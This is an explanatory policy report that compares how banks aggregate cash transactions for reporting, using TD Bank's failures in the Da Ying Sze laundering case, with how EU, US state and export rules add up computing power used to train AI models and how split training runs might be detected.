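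Some employees sent internal reports to the bank's investigators. But the investigations team was understaffed and had a backlog, so it told several branches to stop sending reports about customers it was already examining, unless their unusual activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. FinCEN describes one such instruction that lasted six months. Some employees took these instructions to mean that the bank had approved the activity.

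The senior manager responsible for Bank Secrecy Act compliance also received reports throughout 2020 that totaled the bank's cash and check activity. The February report showed that two companies in Sze's network had bought $8.5 million of official bank checks, $8.3 million of it with cash. She said she hadn't read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were receiving them too, but she was the only recipient.

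The bank could add up the cash by company, and its employees could have told it who was bringing the cash in, but it seldom put both facts in the same report. Even in suspicious activity reports, which give a bank more room to explain what happened, it listed Sze as a subject only six times. Those six reports covered less than 10 percent of the illicit activity he conducted at the bank. After law enforcement told the bank that Sze was making the transactions, it waited almost two years to correct any of the relevant reports.

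According to FinCEN, the missing name on the CTRs led investigators to spend time and resources on the wrong subject. Correct reports would have connected the shell companies through the man who used all of them. But they might not have identified the criminals whose cash he was laundering, because a bank can know who is at its counter without knowing whom that person works for.

### A wrong name can also hide a total

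Sze's deposits were so large that leaving him out didn't prevent a CTR. With smaller deposits, the same mistake could lead the bank to file nothing.

A courier who deposits $9,000 for each of 40 shell companies at one branch on one day has conducted $360,000 in transactions. If the tellers record each account holder as the conductor, the bank's software attributes $9,000 to each of 40 conductors, and none of them passes the reporting threshold. The courier may be guilty of structuring, but the bank's records contain no total that would lead investigators to him.

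Even when the bank records exactly who brought the cash, that person may be only a messenger. An employee who deposits his employer's takings has no stake in the money. A nominee who deposits drug money in his own account may look just like a successful shopkeeper. Knowing who made the deposit helps investigators decide whom to question first, but it doesn't establish who owns the cash.

Once tellers have recorded the right names, the bank still has to decide which records refer to the same person.

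| What goes wrong | What really happened | What the bank's records show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teller names the account holders instead of the courier | One man deposited $6,000 for each of two companies | Two people with $6,000 each | The bank misses a $12,000 total |
| The software treats one person as two | Maria Lopez deposited $6,000, then $5,000 as M. Lopez-Diaz | Two people with $6,000 and $5,000 | The bank misses an $11,000 total |
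| The software treats two people as one | Two men named John Smith deposited $6,000 and $5,000 | One person with $11,000 | The bank files a CTR it didn't owe |

### Matching one person's records

A Social Security number is the obvious way to recognize Maria Lopez under both names, because two people shouldn't have the same one. It works only if the bank has recorded the number correctly each time.

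TD Bank filed more than 1,000 CTRs with incomplete or wrong information, according to FinCEN. In many cases the bank hadn't collected any identification, such as a Social Security number, for the people conducting the transactions. Its CTR software didn't check whether an employee had entered an identifying number. The bank knew about this defect by 2019, gave it a low priority and still hadn't fixed it in 2021. Software that rejected CTRs with an empty field would have been an inexpensive improvement, although employees could still have entered the wrong person's number. On some of the few CTRs that did list Sze, employees entered the driver's license numbers of his co-conspirators.

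Errors can also arise after an employee has entered everything correctly. A bank usually links all of a customer's accounts to one internal customer number. TD Bank linked some accounts to the wrong numbers, which left about 5.2 million accounts, belonging to more than 2.5 million customers, without a score in its customer risk-rating system. FinCEN discussed this as a failure to identify high-risk customers and did not connect it to missed CTRs. But any software that totals cash by customer number would be vulnerable to the same kind of error. If a woman's checking and savings accounts had different customer numbers, a $6,000 deposit in each could appear to come from two people.

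Walk-in customers are even harder to trace because they have no customer number and some banks don't record who makes a small deposit. Recording every depositor's name would help, but a courier could give a different name at each branch unless tellers also checked identification, which would slow the line.

Banks can also look for details that supposedly separate customers share. In 2019 a TD Bank team examined accounts whose holders were sending money to Colombia and found that some of the accounts had been opened on the same day with the same address. In a related scheme, a laundering network used the same Venezuelan passports for several accounts, and sometimes used one passport to get several debit cards for a single account. Customers used accounts opened by corrupt employees to withdraw $39 million from cash machines in Colombia, in 194,940 withdrawals averaging about $200.

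TD Bank had no branches in Colombia, and the same-day rule covers only domestic branches, so these withdrawals probably didn't count toward a CTR. But the shared addresses and passports show how a bank could use information it already has to find one group behind many names. The team recommended that the bank look for similar accounts and investigate whether employees were involved. The bank made none of the recommended changes over the next eighteen months, partly because managers worried about the "customer experience".

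### Combining people who have nothing to do with each other

The same clues can wrongly link separate people. Two students at one address may have no financial connection, and a father and son may share both a name and an address. If a bank's software matches people too readily, it will treat two customers as one and report cash that did not have to be reported.

If a bank makes its matching stricter, for example by requiring the same name, date of birth and tax number, it will combine fewer strangers' transactions but miss more people who appear under two names or whose tax number is missing. Accepting a similar name and the same address has the opposite effect. The bank can reduce both errors at once only by collecting better information or having an employee check doubtful matches, and both cost money.

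Banks have some reason to accept a few unnecessary CTRs, since a CTR doesn't accuse anyone and a missed one can lead to a penalty. But an unnecessary report links an innocent person to someone else's cash in a government database. It can also confuse investigators, a problem officials described to GAO with CTRs that list hundreds of people and businesses.

A correct total can also cause confusion. In the 1992 example of the married couple, the bank properly combined two withdrawals from a joint account, $4,000 by the wife and $7,000 by the husband. An investigator still needs to know the separate amounts, because the reported total of $11,000 doesn't show how much each person withdrew.

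How often banks fail to connect deposits is difficult to measure, because a bank that misses a connection files no report to check. The 564 faulty CTRs don't provide a general error rate, because investigators found them by looking for one man's transactions at one bank. Those reports also named the wrong conductor, which is a different error from failing to add transactions together. TD Bank had trouble checking its own reporting. It filed more than 4,000 CTRs late, covering over $150 million, and its managers said this was partly because they couldn't track all cash transactions and compare the reports they owed with those they had filed.

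An auditor could estimate the rate at a bank by sampling days, identifying depositors from video and other records, and recalculating everyone's totals. This would be slow and would still miss couriers who worked for the same undisclosed owner.

### What ownership records can add

When the cash goes into a company's account, a bank can also look at who owns the company. A rule that FinCEN issued in 2016 requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of their business customers. These include anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus someone who controls it, according to the investor newsletter article *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File* (Gayed, 2026).

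If Anna owns both a café and a garage, her bank should have her name in both files. That alone doesn't allow the bank to add the two companies' cash together, because FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent. But the bank can use the shared name to identify which companies to check for signs that they aren't independent. The FFIEC's manual for bank examiners says ownership information may help a bank decide on whose behalf a transaction took place.

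The 25 percent test can miss some owners. A bank must identify all four people who own equal shares of a company, but if there are five, each has only 20 percent, and the bank may have to identify only whoever controls the company. Someone who owns a fifth of each of ten companies could be missing from the bank's records for all ten.

Nominees are a more serious problem, because the bank starts with what the customer tells it. Checking a nominee's driver's license proves his identity, but not that he really owns the company. For Sze's shell companies, an ownership form would most likely have listed the same nominees as the CTRs. A teller who watched Sze count out the cash while the account holder sat behind him had better evidence of who was in charge than such a form would have provided.

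Banks also don't always act on the connections they can see. From March 2021, another group of TD Bank customers, which claimed to deal in gold, diamonds and jewelry, used accounts at the bank for at least five shell companies. The bank knew the companies were connected because the same people could sign for their accounts. The group put more than $122 million in cash into a single account, so the bank could see that total without combining companies. It still filed no suspicious activity report until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, more than 13 months after the accounts opened. Years earlier, the bank had switched off the monitoring rule for large cash deposits by businesses, which would have produced about 161 alerts on that account.

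### Changes to the ownership rules in 2025 and 2026

Each bank's ownership files cover only its own customers. If Anna's café and garage use different banks, neither bank's file shows that she owns both. A central register could show that she does. For a time, a separate law required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN.

In 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from the duty to report their beneficial owners. The revised rule took effect on March 26, according to *FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters and Summaries*, a list from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors. Sanneh (2026) wrote in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration had "eliminated most U.S. beneficial ownership reporting". Banks still had to ask their business customers who owned them, so the banks' files became a more important source of ownership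 information.

Until February 2026, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened another account. A FinCEN order dated February 13 lifted this requirement. A bank now has to check the owners when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for a new check. FinCEN considered the change unlikely to undermine the law's risk-based approach, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government.

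On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed making the change permanent. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm welcomed the change because it saw little value in repeatedly collecting the same information from the same customer.

Gayed reports that FinCEN estimates companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions the rule covers. FinCEN assumed that each institution opens 1.5 such accounts on each of 250 business days, but acknowledged having limited information to support this. The figure also includes companies' first accounts, which will still require a check, so the proposal would remove fewer than 5.46 million checks a year.

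WilmerHale's argument is persuasive when a company's owners haven't changed, but a bank might not notice when they do. Suppose Anna opens an account for her café in 2027, sells the café to Ben in 2028, and Ben opens a second account for it in 2029. Under the old rule, the bank would have had to ask again in 2029 who owned the café. Under the proposal, it could continue to list Anna unless it learned of the sale or its own procedures required an update. If it still listed Anna and Ben also owned a bakery at the same bank, the bank would have no ownership record connecting the two businesses. The proposal would still allow a bank to avoid this by asking at every account opening.

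The proposal also includes stricter terms in response to President Trump's executive order on immigration-related financial risks. Banks identifying a company's owner could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a substitute. FinCEN would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it.

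The change to the numbers could make matching harder. The proposal covers only the ownership rules, so a CTR could still identify a man by his individual taxpayer number. If he isn't a US person, the bank's ownership file on his company might identify him by his passport number. The bank's software would then need his name, date of birth or address to connect his cash deposits with his company's.

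## How do existing and proposed rules add up computing power?

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. They do this on specialized chips, which they own or rent from a compute provider such as a cloud company. Several governments have set thresholds for the computing power used in training. A company that exceeds a threshold may have to publish safety information, notify a regulator or get a license.

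Computing power, like cash, is easy to divide. A developer can train a model in stages over several months or rent chips from two cloud companies at once, so thresholds based on computing power also need aggregation rules.

Governments count computing power largely because they can't easily measure what a model can do. The European Commission decided it was not feasible to list the abilities that would bring a model under EU law, so it used the computing power used in training as an indicator, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable, but this is only a rough guide because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it.

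### Two kinds of total

Some rules add up the computation that goes into one model, whoever supplied the chips. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. (WilmerHale describes the unit as operations per second, but the EU threshold is a total, not a speed.)

Other rules add up the computing power that a customer buys or rents. US export rules measure this as a speed, called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI models, has a TPP of about 15,800.

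### The EU's total for each model

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has such abilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

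The Act's preamble says the total includes pre-training, the long first stage of training on a broad collection of data, and fine-tuning, the later training that adapts the model. It also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, training material produced by another model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. No stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds it.

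The EU sets no fixed period for adding up a model's computing power. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and the developer's later work on it as part of the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by waiting a year before fine-tuning.

The guidelines also cover smaller models made from larger ones. A developer can "distill" a large model by training a small one on its outputs, or "quantize" it by storing its numbers less precisely. Either process may take little computation, but the developer must add the computation that went into the original model.

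If another company modifies the model, the guidelines generally make that company responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt another developer's model, itself trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would therefore not take on the original developer's duties, even though the two amounts add up to 10^25.

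The developer adds up the computing power from its own records. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, or estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and give its estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A cloud company that rented out the chips also has usage records, but the Act doesn't require it to report them.

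A bank may learn a customer's daily total only after she has left, but a developer usually budgets for a training run in advance. It is therefore reasonable to expect the developer to give notice before its computing total passes the threshold.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's AI Office got full enforcement powers a year later, including fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

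### California and New York

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train becomes a "frontier model" if its developer later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

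That list doesn't mention generating synthetic data, which the EU includes, so a developer may get two different totals for the same model.

*California SB 53* (2025) also takes into account who used the computing power. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough to pass the threshold. A startup that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power therefore doesn't seem to become one. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law automatically adds related companies' revenue together, whereas a bank combines related companies' cash transactions only if it finds that the companies don't operate independently.

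Neither EU nor California law adds up the computing power used to train a developer's separate models. A developer could train ten models from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations each, or 9 × 10^26 in all, without producing a frontier model under California law, though each model would be far above the EU threshold. The California legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass more laws.

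SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, but complained that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity" and got the legislature to agree to changes. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

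New York's original act covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and its computing cost more than $100 million. A developer efficient enough to exceed 10^26 operations for $80 million would have escaped the law. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

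New York gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. The department could presumably use those powers to clarify how developers should count computing power. Cooley lists ownership disclosures among New York's additions to the California model. These disclosures might help the department notice that two developers have the same owner.

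| Choice | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose computation | All that goes into one model, including any larger model it came from | All that goes into one model, including later modifications |
| Which places | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| What period | The life of the model | The life of the model |
| What counts | More than 10^25 FLOP, including synthetic data | More than 10^26 operations; no mention of synthetic data |
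| What the developer must know | Its own total, or that it will pass the threshold | Its own total, or how much it intends to use |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | California's in force; New York's begins January 1, 2027 |

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

None of these laws requires a cloud company to report what its customers are doing. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, proposed a rule that would require it.

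The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report dealings with foreigners that "could result in the training of a large AI model" useful for malicious hacking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The identification duty would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, so a customer could not have avoided it by renting through one.

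The proposal set no computing threshold. It left the technical definition of a large model to the Secretary of Commerce, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes. President Biden's 2023 executive order, one of two orders behind the proposal, had supplied a temporary definition, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very fast cluster of machines in a single data center. A developer could arguably have escaped that definition by using two data centers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

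Cloud companies would have had to judge for themselves whether a customer might be training such a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. This is closer to deciding whether to file a SAR than to adding up cash for a CTR. The judgment is difficult because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer is running on them.

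If a foreign developer had split a training run between two cloud companies, each would have seen only its own part. Commerce could have connected the two parts from the companies' reports, but only if both companies had recognized that their part could belong to a large run.

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### A yearly allowance for each chip buyer

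The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took a different approach. It would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Under its Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception, each recipient could take up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Recipients in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo could not use the exception.

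BIS described this as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models" in its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* says there was no limit on the number of shipments, so a buyer could take 1,700 chips in one delivery or in 17 deliveries of 100.

A calendar-year limit is easy to track, but buyers can plan around it. A buyer could have taken 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January without a license. Form 8300 has no such gap because a business adds up payments over any twelve months instead of starting again on January 1.

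The allowance covered purchases from all sellers, but no seller could see what the others had shipped. If a buyer ordered 1,000 H100s from each of two suppliers, each order would look acceptable, but together they would exceed the limit by about 300 chips. BIS therefore made the buyer track its own total and, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, tell BIS when it reached the limit.

Two other provisions made the total easier to track. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country, so one company could not use it to stock up on chips and pass them to another. BIS also created a code, C75, for exporters to enter in the government's electronic export system. Officials could in principle have used the code to add up each buyer's shipments and check the buyer's own count. But the system records exports from the United States, so it would generally have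 missed chips shipped from one foreign country to another.

Here the buyer counts its own purchases, whereas with cash a bank or dealer tracks the customer's transactions. The buyer knows about all its purchases, but it also has the most to gain from miscounting them.

BIS gave companies 120 days to prepare for most of the rule, according to its questions and answers (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)). In May 2025, as that period was ending, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the system was never properly tested. An older requirement remained in force. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS confirmed this in May 2026.

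BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The yearly allowance is almost certainly gone, because the law firm Morrison Foerster says BIS kept a different license exception, for chip manufacturing.

### A cap on sales to China

BIS has also set a limit that applies to all buyers in a market combined. In January 2026 it began to decide case by case whether to license exports to China and Macau of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what US customers receive for use in the United States. If US customers receive 100,000 of a chip for domestic use, customers in China and Macau can receive at most 50,000 in total.

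Splitting an order among several Chinese companies doesn't get around the cap, because the cap applies to the product, not the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the recipient must also screen its remote users to keep out anyone the export rules bar.

### Renting chips in another country

Limits on chip sales don't cover customers who rent computing power. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips could pay a data center in Malaysia to run its work on them. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export. US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from serving such customers remotely, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

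A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that gap. The Treasury, which is also responsible for the cash-reporting rules, and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The details below come mainly from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

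The rule adds together capacity at "linked data centers", which operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. If a Chinese company uses 8 million TPP in Malaysia and 5 million in Indonesia, the total is 13 million if the two sites are linked. Otherwise, each site is counted separately and neither exceeds the threshold. The cash-reporting law counts a bank's domestic branches together because they belong to the same bank, whereas this rule depends on how the data centers work together. A customer who rents 7 million TPP from each of two unconnected cloud companies would apparently stay below the threshold.

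It is less clear whether the rule also adds different customers together. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity". Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 7 million TPP at one data center. The exporter would need a license if the rule combines them for a total of 14 million, but not if it counts each company separately. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how BIS aggregates computing power.

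The rule has no aggregation window because it limits how much capacity a customer can use, not how long. A customer with access to 11 million TPP stays below the rule's threshold even after several years. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, it could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months.

Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. The Treasury similarly explained in 1987 that a bank can't escape its duty through willful blindness. The November rule also calls for exporters and data centers to check customers for direct or indirect ownership ties to the listed countries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

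The exporter's knowledge at the time of the transaction matters, but a later change of use can also require a license, such as when a data center starts with only Indian customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold. Data centers already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The rule exempts qualifying commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

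| Choice | 2024 cloud proposal | LPP allowance | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose computing power | Each foreign customer's | Each recipient's | That of companies with headquarters or a parent in a listed country, perhaps all together |
| Which places | One cloud company's services | Purchases from all sellers | One data center, or several linked ones |
| What period | None stated | A calendar year | None; the limit is on capacity |
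| What counts | Training of a large model, with no figure set | Up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips received | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Who must know what | The cloud company: that a large training run is possible | The recipient: its own total | The exporter: that the chips will serve such customers above the threshold |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently never final | Unenforced from May 2025, almost certainly removed in November 2026 | In force |

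### A bill on voluntary reports

Before BIS issued the November rule, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a different way to involve cloud companies. They introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026, because, in Gottheimer's words, China could get around export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a foreign adversary is misusing their services, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

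Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December. Like SARs, reports under the bill would depend on suspicion, but they would be voluntary for cloud companies, whereas banks must file SARs when the conditions are met.

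## Which lessons carry over from cash to computing power?

In May 2023 Microsoft called for cloud companies to check who was using their most powerful machines, much as banks check their customers. That October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed plan modeled on the Bank Secrecy Act.

Under one proposal, a compute provider would keep a running total of the FLOP each customer used, which it could calculate from the chip-hours it billed. Warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold would prompt the provider to verify the customer's identity and ownership. The provider would cut off access if it hadn't finished these checks by the time the customer reached the threshold. A bank, by contrast, files a currency transaction report after the cash has changed hands.

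Egan and Heim also took some warnings from the history of cash reporting. Few banks obeyed the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then tried harder to avoid them, and Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to do the same by breaking large projects into smaller ones. (They date the crime of structuring to 2001, but Congress created it in 1986.)

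*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that billing records are enough for providers to estimate how much computing a customer has used, a practice it calls "compute accounting". It recommends tracking both the total and the speed at which a customer can compute. A customer who splits a model's training between two providers may never reach the threshold at either, but the speed could still reveal the training.

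*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system, describes such checks as "a natural extension of [their] success in finance." This overstates their success, since TD Bank had identification rules and still filed hundreds of CTRs that left out the man who brought in the cash.

The idea had made little progress in US law by mid-2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. Providers probably know something about their largest customers, but CNAS considered this a poor substitute for formal checks and reports.

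### A training run that takes 96 days

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 rented chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform about 10^24 FLOP a day, so they reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, after about 96 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies each chip does roughly half as much useful work as assumed here.

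A rule that copied the banks' one-day window and kept the 10^26 threshold would never apply to this developer, who uses only about 1 percent of the threshold each day. Passing the threshold in one day would take almost 3 million chips. A one-day window works better for cash because a customer can hand over a million dollars in minutes.

A 90-day window would also narrowly miss the run, because the chips perform about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A twelve-month window would catch it on the 97th day. But if the developer used 7,500 chips instead of 30,000, the run would take 386 days, and no twelve-month total would reach the threshold.

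Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, suggest a way to choose the window. They say a large training run typically takes about 100 days and assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months. A developer who took three years or more would fall too far behind the field to be a serious concern. An 18-month window would catch the run on 7,500 chips.

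Suppose the developer uses all 30,000 chips but rents a quarter of them from each of four providers. Each provider sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, however long its window. The table compares several rules that might catch the run, assuming that the total is slightly above 10^26 FLOP and that other customers' chips run at the same speed.

| Rule | When does it catch the run at one provider? | When does it catch the run split among four? | Which ordinary customers would it also flag? |
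|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in one day at one provider | Never | Never | Almost none |
| 10^26 FLOP in twelve months at one provider | Day 97 | Never | A company that runs a finished chatbot on 10,000 chips all year |
| 10^25 FLOP in twelve months at one provider | Day 10 | Day 39 | A weather forecaster that uses 1,000 chips all year |
| 10^26 FLOP in twelve months, added up in a register shared by all providers | Day 97 | Day 97 | The chatbot company, even if it spreads its 10,000 chips over several providers |
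| Access to more than about 2,600 chips at one provider | Day 1 | Day 1 | Anyone who rents that many chips, even for an afternoon |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 catches the split run without cooperation between providers, but the developer could then use eleven providers instead of four. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support the largest training runs. That may not rule out an eleven-way split, because each provider would need to supply only about 2,700 chips, and more companies can supply that many than the full 30,000.

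Heim and colleagues expect a threshold set just above today's largest runs to discourage splitting. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this argument holds for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a developer could hide a run barely above 10^26 by splitting it between two providers.

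A shared register would add the four shares together. It would still need a long window, because the four providers' combined total is only about 10^24 FLOP a day.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something close to a register. Each provider would add up each customer's jobs, check the result against the chip-hours it had billed, and send the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an accredited auditor twice a year. If BIS received all the reports, it could add a customer's totals across providers and reporting periods, so a training run would not escape notice just because it straddled the end of June. But the reports could come too late to stop a run, since one that began on January 1 would be over by early April.

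The last row of the table limits computing speed instead of total computation. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a leading model. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, a three-year minimum puts the limit at about 2,600 of these chips. Each provider in the example supplies 7,500, so each could flag the developer on the first day without hearing from the other three.

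Flagging customers by their computing capacity rather than their total use is the most useful idea in the research, because it doesn't require competitors to cooperate. Cash reporting has no close parallel, but the November 2026 export rule also limits capacity. When a provider flags a customer, it can't yet know whether the customer will train a large model or finish a small job the same day. Seferis and Fist would therefore have someone inspect flagged customers rather than assume they had broken a rule.

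### Whose computing power should a provider add up?

A stranger can deposit $4,000 in cash in someone else's account without giving a name. But a customer who rents thousands of advanced chips needs an account and usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, as Egan and Heim point out, so the provider always knows which account to charge.

A company that rents out chips may not know who is behind an account. A developer could rent chips through several shell companies, just as Da Ying Sze deposited cash through companies registered to other people. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to report their owners would make this harder, but FinCEN exempted domestic companies from it in 2025.

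Providers have one advantage over banks because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. A provider can therefore investigate each of these customers closely, which a bank couldn't do for every restaurant that deposits $11,000. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

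Resellers make it harder to decide whose rentals to add together. Suppose a cloud company rents 10,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them to 50 unrelated customers. If the cloud company counts all the chips as the reseller's, it will flag a large total that no single customer used. It will also miss a developer who rents from three resellers at once. FinCEN faced a similar problem with armored cars and told banks to add up cash by customer instead of by carrier. But those banks knew whose cash was in each delivery, whereas a cloud company may not know who the reseller's customers are.

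Egan and Heim would have providers investigate the reselling of computing power where it matters. The reseller could instead count its customers' use itself, since it has to bill them, but a regulator would then have to supervise many more companies.

The supply chain can also cross borders. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 chips. Both arrangements were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. A US register that covered only American cloud companies could have missed them.

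### Splitting a run is harder than splitting a pile of cash

A cloud company can add up a customer's use across its own data centers fairly easily, as a bank can add up a customer's cash transactions across its domestic branches. In both industries, combining records from competing companies is much harder. The United States has thousands of banks, but if Seferis and Fist are right, fewer than ten cloud companies can support the largest training runs, so a register shared by those companies is realistic.

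Splitting a training run also has more drawbacks than splitting cash. A customer who divides $27,000 among three banks still has $27,000, but a developer who divides a training run among three data centers may end up with a slower run or a worse model. The chips have to update one another several times a second as the model learns, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and the distance between sites makes this harder. A developer who uses the providers one after another avoids most of this problem but has to move the half-trained model each time.

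Distance between chips is becoming less of an obstacle to training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe newer methods that let chips exchange updates less often, in many cases by a factor of about 500. They think these methods make it much more feasible to split a run among providers, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They also say that splitting will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and that work on customer checks isn't keeping up.

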